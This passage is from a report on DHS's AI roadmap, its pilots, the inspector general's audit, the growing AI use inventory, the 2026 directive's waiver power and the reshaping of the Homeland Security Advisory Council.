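DHS published its first AI roadmap on 18 March 2024, setting out its plans for the year. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Roadmap; Alejandro Mayorkas Quoted*, those plans included building the technical infrastructure to adopt AI across the department and establishing rigorous ways to test it.

The roadmap also announced three pilots of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Mattson and Freel (2024), in *Department of Homeland Security unveils new Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, described them for county governments:

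- The Federal Emergency Management Agency would help local governments draft plans to reduce the damage from disasters, using publicly available information.
- Homeland Security Investigations would summarise investigative reports, to help find fentanyl networks and combat child sexual exploitation.
- USCIS would create training materials adapted to the needs of individual immigration officers.

The investigations pilot matched two of the task force's four priorities. The other two pilots matched none of those priorities and none of the examples the council's subcommittee had given. The subcommittee had, however, named faster migrant processing, which better-trained officers might help to achieve.

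In October 2024 DHS announced that all three tests had succeeded, FedScoop reported in *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. DHS was judging its own projects, and success can mean several things. A system that summarises investigative reports may save time but leave out a detail that matters to a case, so its error rate is as important as its speed. In January 2025 DHS released a playbook for other public bodies that described the pilots' outcomes.

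The department also needed people to build and check such systems, so it began a campaign, the AI Corps, to hire 50 specialists. DHS (2024) announced the first 10 that June. They included data scientists, software engineers and experts in the safe use of AI, and were to work on subjects from fentanyl to immigration services. The press accounts of the council's AI report do not mention a hiring campaign, so no known recommendation corresponds to the AI Corps.

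### How DHS's actions compare with the recommendations

Press accounts give three pieces of advice from the public report. The table pairs each with the closest action DHS is known to have taken.

| The council's advice | Closest DHS action | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a central AI office | Named a Chief AI Officer on 14 September 2023; no separate office is known | Partial match, announced on the day of the vote; no source links the two |
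| Make better use of DHS data | Told its agencies to share AI models and related data, September 2026 | Partial match; follows a White House memorandum of April 2025 |
| Keep people involved in AI decisions | Barred AI as the sole basis for enforcement or for denying benefits, January 2025 | Close match; no source links the two |

DHS did not publicly credit the council with any of these actions. Mayorkas spoke about the council's influence on AI at the September 2023 meeting, but did not tie it to a recommendation. By contrast, DHS leaders presented the department's customer experience directorate as a response to earlier council advice, according to Potomac Officers Club. Because DHS credited the council in that case, the lack of credit for the AI actions is some evidence, though weak, that the council's advice did not lead to them.

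The closest match is on human involvement. In January 2025, days before President Trump took office, DHS replaced 139-06 with a longer policy, Directive 139-08. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reports that the new directive barred staff from relying on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions, or for denying government benefits. The council could have influenced this ban, which came 16 months after its amendment. But the face recognition directive already contained a similar ban when the council voted, so DHS may simply have extended its own rule to other kinds of AI.

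DHS asked Congress for money to prepare data before it issued any instruction to share data. Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)* quotes a budget request for 2025 that includes a $5 million change for AI, part of it to prepare data for use in AI models. DHS justified the request by citing Biden's executive order, forthcoming guidance from the White House budget office, its own missions and the task force's charter. DHS is not known to have acted on the data lakes that the subcommittee wanted it to use.

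### The inspector general's audit

The fullest outside check on this work came from DHS's Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* (2025) reports that the office released its audit on 30 January 2025. The auditors examined how far DHS had developed and applied AI policies as its use of AI grew between 2022 and 2023. The press accounts do not explain how the auditors gathered evidence or whether they tested any AI tools. The reported findings concern the department's rules, staff and records, with little on the tools' accuracy.

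The auditors credited DHS with appointing a Chief AI Officer, issuing guidance and setting up the task force. But DHS had never written the implementation plan promised in its 2020 strategy. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), the auditors regarded this as the root of the other problems. Mayorkas had asked the council for advice on developing the department's AI strategy, yet nearly two years later the auditors were still telling the task force to evaluate and update that strategy.

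Oversight of privacy and civil rights was also weak. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* gives the most detail. The DHS Privacy Office reviews programmes for compliance with privacy law and policy, but it had no formal process for prioritising reviews or confirming that staff had finished them. An internal check in 2024 had found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted but not completed a method for assessing AI's risks to people's rights. Both offices were short of resources.

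The department's public list of its AI uses was also unreliable. DHS had no formal process for checking the entries, and by the auditors' count it had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system. A year earlier, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, had found that one of the two cybersecurity uses DHS listed was not AI.

DHS agreed with all 20 of the inspector general's recommendations, which included updating the strategy, developing a framework for managing AI risks, tracking privacy reviews properly, finishing the civil rights method and making sure its AI programmes used accurate data. Many of these jobs would have suited the council's proposed central office, if that office could enforce policy. DHS had created a senior post and a task force, but the agencies' records were still incomplete.

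Agreement also did not guarantee action, particularly as the audit appeared just after a change of president. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS picks new CIO with deep DOGE roots*, cites a ProPublica report that DHS closed its civil rights office, which was supposed to finish the method for assessing AI. According to the same report, Kyle Schutt was partly responsible for the closure. He had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and in August 2026 DHS was preparing to make him its chief information officer.

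### Criticism from immigration groups and the growing inventory

Mijente and Just Futures Law, two immigrants' rights groups, began studying the department's AI in early 2024 and published the report *Automating Deportation* later that year. Paromita Shah, who runs Just Futures Law, wrote in *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) that before Trump's second term, people were already worried about how little the public knew of DHS's AI tools.

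DHS does not seem to have answered the two groups directly. When it published an updated inventory in December 2024, it defended its record in general terms and said it was exceeding the government's standards on transparency (DHS, 2024). The audit released six weeks later supports the critics more than the department. The inventory had once omitted ICE's face recognition system, so outsiders could not use it to judge the department's use of AI in immigration enforcement.

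DHS's inventory of AI uses had 41 entries in September 2023 and listed 158 active uses in December 2024. The version it published in January 2026 had 238, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, since DHS had left out many uses before, but ICE's total nearly doubled in a single year.

Law enforcement was the largest category, with 86 uses. CBP had 49 of these and ICE had 29. The uses included tools to process tips from the public, analyse social media and find anomalies in passports. The 2024 inventory listed 70 uses under "law and justice", but DHS changed its categories, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

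DHS classed 35 of the 86 as "high impact", which the White House budget office defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The January 2025 directive banned AI only as the *sole* basis for enforcement. An officer could therefore give an AI result the most weight and still comply, as long as something else also supported the decision. The council may have asked for more than this in its amendment.

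### The revised AI policy of 2026

The Trump administration revised Directive 139-08, and the new version took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, describes it as mostly in line with the old one. DHS removed or edited language on equity and underserved communities. Its chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now has to ensure only that it complies with them.

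The most disputed change lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. He said the waiver power keeps the directive from being a real rule. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expected that a capable Chief AI Officer could always find a justification for a waiver.

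Wilkinson does not report any use of the power so far, and many organisations allow exceptions to their internal rules. Still, the critics have a strong point about secrecy, because if DHS does not have to announce a waiver, people affected by a prohibited use of AI may never learn that the department has allowed it. The power also complicates the case for a central AI office, because the central official can now excuse agencies from the rules.

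In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud in advance. The directive still bans "improper" large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of people's behaviour. ICE told Wilkinson that it would assess whether any use of AI under the contract was consistent with the directive. Even without a waiver, whether the directive permits such uses depends largely on what DHS considers improper.

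The revised directive also requires DHS to share its AI code, models and related data across the department and the wider government, and to publish code for others to use. These requirements follow the budget office's April 2025 memorandum on AI. Bowman welcomed the possible gain in transparency but warned that one agency might reuse a model that another had reviewed for a different purpose. A tool built to sort benefit applications, for example, would raise new questions if investigators used it to choose targets.

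DHS has therefore kept the post of Chief AI Officer, the inventory and, in much-revised form, the AI policy from the Mayorkas years. It is unclear whether the task force, the AI Corps and the face recognition directive are still in place.

### The council after January 2025

On 20 January 2025, acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all DHS advisory committee memberships in a memorandum that took effect immediately. He presented this as a way of eliminating the "misuse of resources". Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examines major cyber incidents, lost its outside members while investigating a Chinese hack of telecommunications systems.

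A letter published nine days later by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the decision "brash and shortsighted". It accepted that every President has a right to his own advisers but urged the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements. Critics had said much the same when Mayorkas dismissed most of the council in 2021.

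The AI Safety and Security Board presumably lost its members too, but press reports do not name it, and it is unclear whether DHS formally dissolved it.

The council survived, although its seats were empty. On 11 March 2025, the day its charter was due to expire, Noem announced that renewing it was necessary in the public interest, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary makes structural changes to the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC)* (2025). A day later, DHS gave notice that it was ending some of its other discretionary committees. The Secretary will have to decide by March 2027 whether to renew the council again.

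The council gained 22 new members in June 2025, according to *DHS Unveils New Homeland Security Advisory Council Members* (Edwards, 2025). *Trump announces appointments to the Homeland Security Advisory Council* (Washington Examiner, 2025) lists among them Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York; Henry McMaster, the governor of South Carolina; Mark Levin, a broadcaster; and Corey Lewandowski, a former Trump campaign manager. DHS called the council "America First" and described its members as experts "committed to fulfilling President Trump's agenda". This nearly confirmed North's complaint about such councils, although DHS still promised "independent advice".

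The council was to hold its first meeting within days. The Washington Examiner gave the date as 2 July, while PolicyRisk's *Homeland Security Council Meets, and the Public Can Watch Online* (2025), a summary of the official notice, gave 30 June. The notice described a three-hour livestreamed session to introduce the new leaders and discuss their goals and tasks. The Washington Examiner reported that the council's website then listed no recommendations since Trump's return. The latest was a June 2024 report on online child exploitation.

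Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, added three members in September 2026: Mark Blair, who runs training at a sheriff's office in Florida; Lindsey de la Torre, the founder of a national security company; and Louis Gregory, an entertainment producer and former law enforcement official. In its announcement, which Newsroom America republished as *DHS Secretary Mullin Appoints Three New Members to Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2026), DHS highlighted their experience in policing, business and public service and did not mention AI.
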